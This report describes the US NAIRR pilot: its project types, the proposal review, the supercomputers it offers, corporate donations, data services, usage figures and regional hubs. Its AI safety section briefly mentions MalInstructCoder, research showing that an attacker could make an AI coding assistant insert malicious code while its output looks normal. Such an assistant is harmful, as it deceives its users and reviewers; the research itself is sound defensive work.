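- Start-up projects get a limited amount of one resource for up to three months, usually to test software and measure how much computing a larger project would need. The applicant fills in an online form and gets an answer within two weeks.
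- Full-scale projects run for up to 12 months and require a three-page proposal. The first call, in 2024, was for projects lasting six months.
- Classroom projects serve university courses and short training programs. The instructor or a teaching assistant has to provide most of the technical support.
- Deep partnerships are closer collaborations with particular companies, each with its own terms and deadlines.

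In January 2026 NAIRR added sandboxes, isolated environments where people can experiment before they request anything larger, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*.

### A full-scale request

The three pages cover the research goal, the computing and storage required, any help the team will want from the provider's staff, and the team's experience. Michael and Middelkoop compare reviewing the computing estimate to grading a math problem. In one of their weak examples, the applicants request 18,000 hours on machines with four graphics processors (GPUs) each, or 72,000 GPU-hours in total. They cite earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but don't say how many experiments they plan to run.

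In a strong example, a team plans 200 training runs, half on GPUs and half on another type of AI chip. A run took about 500 GPU-hours in the team's earlier work, so the 100 GPU runs need 50,000 GPU-hours. Another example, also marked "excellent", is a request for credits for an OpenAI model. It gives the monthly bill as $1,335, although the prices it quotes add up to $1,375, so clear reasoning evidently matters more than perfect arithmetic.

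Volunteer experts review proposals about once a month, and at least two read each one. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team can start right away, and whether the project needs NAIRR. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the successful proposals to machines. It can grant less than the team requested or substitute a different machine.

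Applicants hear back within three months and then wait one to three weeks for access. In 2024 a decision typically took about six weeks from the monthly cutoff. Teams must share their results openly and submit brief progress reports and a final report.

### The machines

NSF supports most of the supercomputers that NAIRR offers. Michael and Middelkoop list the GPUs in the main ones. The H100 is much faster than the others on their list, and Vista's Grace Hopper chips combine an H100 with a conventional processor.

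| Machine | Location | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 Grace Hopper |
| DeltaAI | University of Illinois | 456 H100 |
| Expanse | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100, 208 V100 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100, 264 V100 |
| Anvil | Purdue University | 80 H100, 64 A100 |
| Delta | University of Illinois | 400 A100, 400 A40 |
| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | 360 A100 |
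| Frontera | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 360 RTX 5000 |
| Lonestar6 | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 48 A100 |

The Department of Energy contributes a testbed at Argonne National Laboratory with specialized AI chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. Some of the machines in the table also serve researchers who apply through ACCESS, NSF's general program for sharing supercomputers, so NAIRR users get only part of the time on those machines.

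### Before and after Summit

In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated the capacity of the NAIRR pilot's first machines at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations per second. That equaled about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but 87.5% of it came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. The other machines together equaled about 600 H100s.

CSET also estimated how much computing NAIRR had allocated. It multiplied the speed of each processor by the hours that projects had received, which gave roughly 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 million billion billion operations. The whole system could have done that much in about ten days at full speed. Researchers got much less than the pilot's theoretical capacity, mainly because most of the machines also did other work. The total was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT,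 once, but it was not enough to train GPT-4.

No single machine replaced Summit, but the university centers added newer chips, mainly on Vista and DeltaAI. The table lists 1,360 H100-type chips, which have more than twice the capacity of the 2024 system without Summit. Adding the older GPUs at their rated speeds brings the total to the equivalent of somewhat under 2,000 H100s, still well below the 2024 figure with Summit. This count is rough, and nobody seems to have properly repeated CSET's estimate. The newer machines are probably more useful to most applicants than Summit was, because a Summit project was expected to need at least a fifth of the machine.

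The most likely successor in scale is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, whose first phase is Vista. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, put the facility's total funding at about $457 million and expected it to start operating in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. It is unclear how much of its computing time will go to NAIRR.

### What companies give

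Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, according to NSF. Vocareum, an education company, offered online programming notebooks for 20,000 students. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change.

In 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park donated one million GPU-hours on H100 chips. At CSET's conversion rate, this comes to about 2.7 yottaFLOPs, nearly as much as everything CSET had counted as allocated in 2024. It equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year, a small number for a large AI company.

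Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, reported that by the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using agency resources and 172 were using industry resources, with some using both. The largest computing awards relied on companies or the Energy Department. She called the partnership model "VERY advantageous".

But by September 2025 the cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause", including one of the pilot's largest gifts. Michael and Middelkoop give no reason, and the companies may have delivered all they had promised.

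Company representatives also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who request only government machines can ask to hide their proposals from the companies, but someone who needs a company's own model cannot. The company could therefore learn about a critical study in advance and have a say in whether to support it. There is no public sign that this has happened. Donations still seem well worth accepting, provided that NAIRR could keep running on federal machines if the companies stopped donating.

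### Data and the secure service

Federal agencies contribute data on subjects such as farming, weather and patents. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI offers Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. Early in the pilot, researchers told NSF that preparing data took significant effort and that storing and moving it was difficult. NSF then invited proposals for data sets to add to NAIRR. Applicants had to describe the likely users, the documentation and the rules for using the data. NSF was still reviewing the proposals in April 2025, and it is unclear which ones it accepted.

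The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, which is for research with sensitive data. Palantir provides software and computing for a national collection of clinical data, and Datavant provides tools for linking a patient's records without revealing who the patient is. NSF still describes the work as "exploring" secure infrastructure.

In July 2026, NSF announced a larger investment of $83 million for integrated data systems. The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin will connect data repositories with computing, including NAIRR. The University of California, San Diego, will expand its National Data Platform, where scientists can find and share data and connect it to computing. San Diego's award is $24.5 million (Hoke, 2026, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*). There are also four smaller projects, including a web-based laboratory at UCLA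 and a service at the University of Tennessee that makes scattered scientific data easier to find and reuse. These awards address the researchers' complaints more directly than extra GPUs would, but the systems will take time to become useful.

### How many people use it

The pilot's first call drew more than 150 requests. By April 2025, the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to Antypas. That is about 58% of requests, but the true approval rate was probably higher because some requests may still have been under review. NSF does not appear to have published an approval rate.

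More than 400 teams had used NAIRR by September 2025, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 teams and 6,000 students in early 2026. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 900 "research teams and educators" in the first two and a half years. Part of the increase may come from this broader way of counting.

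It is harder to tell what research came out of this. NSF's examples include a model at UC San Diego that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A Cornell team used a start-up allocation to build KnotGym, which tests whether AI can tie and untie virtual knots. AI did well at simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

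NSF chose these examples, so they don't show how the average project turned out. They also don't show what the teams would have done without NAIRR. Applicants should already have funding, so some might have found computing elsewhere. NSF could partly fill these gaps by publishing totals from the final reports that every project must submit.

### AI safety research

When the NAIRR pilot started, its first research priority was "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", ahead of health and agriculture (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*). By September 2025 the focus areas no longer included the word "safety", and the first area combined AI for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust". Much of the same research still qualifies, but it is no longer a separate priority.

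Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert malicious code while its work looked normal, and found that the risk was real. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, doctoral students at the University of Utah are checking whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. OpenAI has offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society.

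The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University lets academics study the inside of large models. People who use a model through a company's website normally see only its answers. To learn how the model produced an answer, a researcher needs to read the numbers that pass between its layers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. This requires the model's parameters and enough GPUs to hold them. The Fabric runs the models on shared hardware, including DeltaAI, so researchers can do this without their own cluster. NSF intends it to work for models with a trillion parameters. But it depends on developers releasing their models' parameters, so researchers still can't use it to study the leading companies' best models.

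It is unclear how much of NAIRR's computing goes to safety research overall.

### Does NAIRR narrow the gap?

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs would have to run nonstop for about 17 months to provide the 50,000 GPU-hours in the strong proposal described earlier. A full-scale allocation can let such a researcher do new kinds of research.

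NAIRR has far less computing power than the large companies. CSET noted that Meta alone intended to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, over 250 times the number of H100-type chips on NAIRR's federal machines in September 2025. According to Allen and Taufer, the computing used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months, and industry produced nearly 90% of such models in 2024. NAIRR would have to grow extremely fast just to stop falling further behind. It can more realistically let academics study and adapt models that they could never afford to build.

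NAIRR could also narrow the gap between rich and poor universities, but there is little evidence for this. From 2014 to 2023, before the NAIRR pilot began, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. NAIRR has since reached all 50 states, but a state's largest university may be the only one there that uses it.

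Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, explain why many academics avoid shared machines even when they are free. AI conferences have one deadline after another, and a team can't be sure a shared machine will be available just before one. Applicants must also predict what they will need, which is hard for exploratory research. Many groups therefore prefer small clusters of their own, even though graduate students lose research time maintaining them.

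Start-up requests and sandboxes should help with the second problem. Staff can also help. In June 2025, NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra money to assign a specialist to each of 30 NAIRR projects. Even with this support, a team may still not get machine time in the week before a deadline.

Even an approved award may not lead to research. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR. The terms of eight or nine did not make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university. Seven programs reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda also reports that she was awarded 25 seats on a company's AI service, asked her university for permission to use them, and had received no substantive answer 18 days later.

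This is weak evidence about NAIRR in particular, because the 25 seats had nothing to do with it and the two AI-assisted reviews of the terms often disagreed about whether a researcher could start directly. As a remedy, Lavinda proposes that programs record how many awards lead to any use, how long that takes and whether the use continues. This would take little effort and, for NAIRR, would be more informative than another count of teams.

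### Regional hubs

*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) sets out the rules for NSF's $100 million program for regional hubs, which is meant to reach more institutions, including community colleges. NSF expects to make about ten awards in each round, typically $4 million to $12 million each over five years, with no more than one per state or multi-state region. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026.

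The $100 million pays for technical staff, faculty training, course materials and coordination, but it cannot be spent on computing. The universities must find the money for machines or cloud services from state governments, companies, philanthropists or their own budgets. They must also explain how they will share resources and experience with NAIRR.

This could produce far more computing than NSF could buy with the same money if states and donors contribute, but it could also favor places that are already well off. Allen and Taufer found that in states eligible for NSF's program for places with less research funding, the median research-intensive university spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. The states that most need a hub may therefore have the most trouble paying for its computers. NSF accepts proposals for planning grants,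 which would at least give these states time to look for money.
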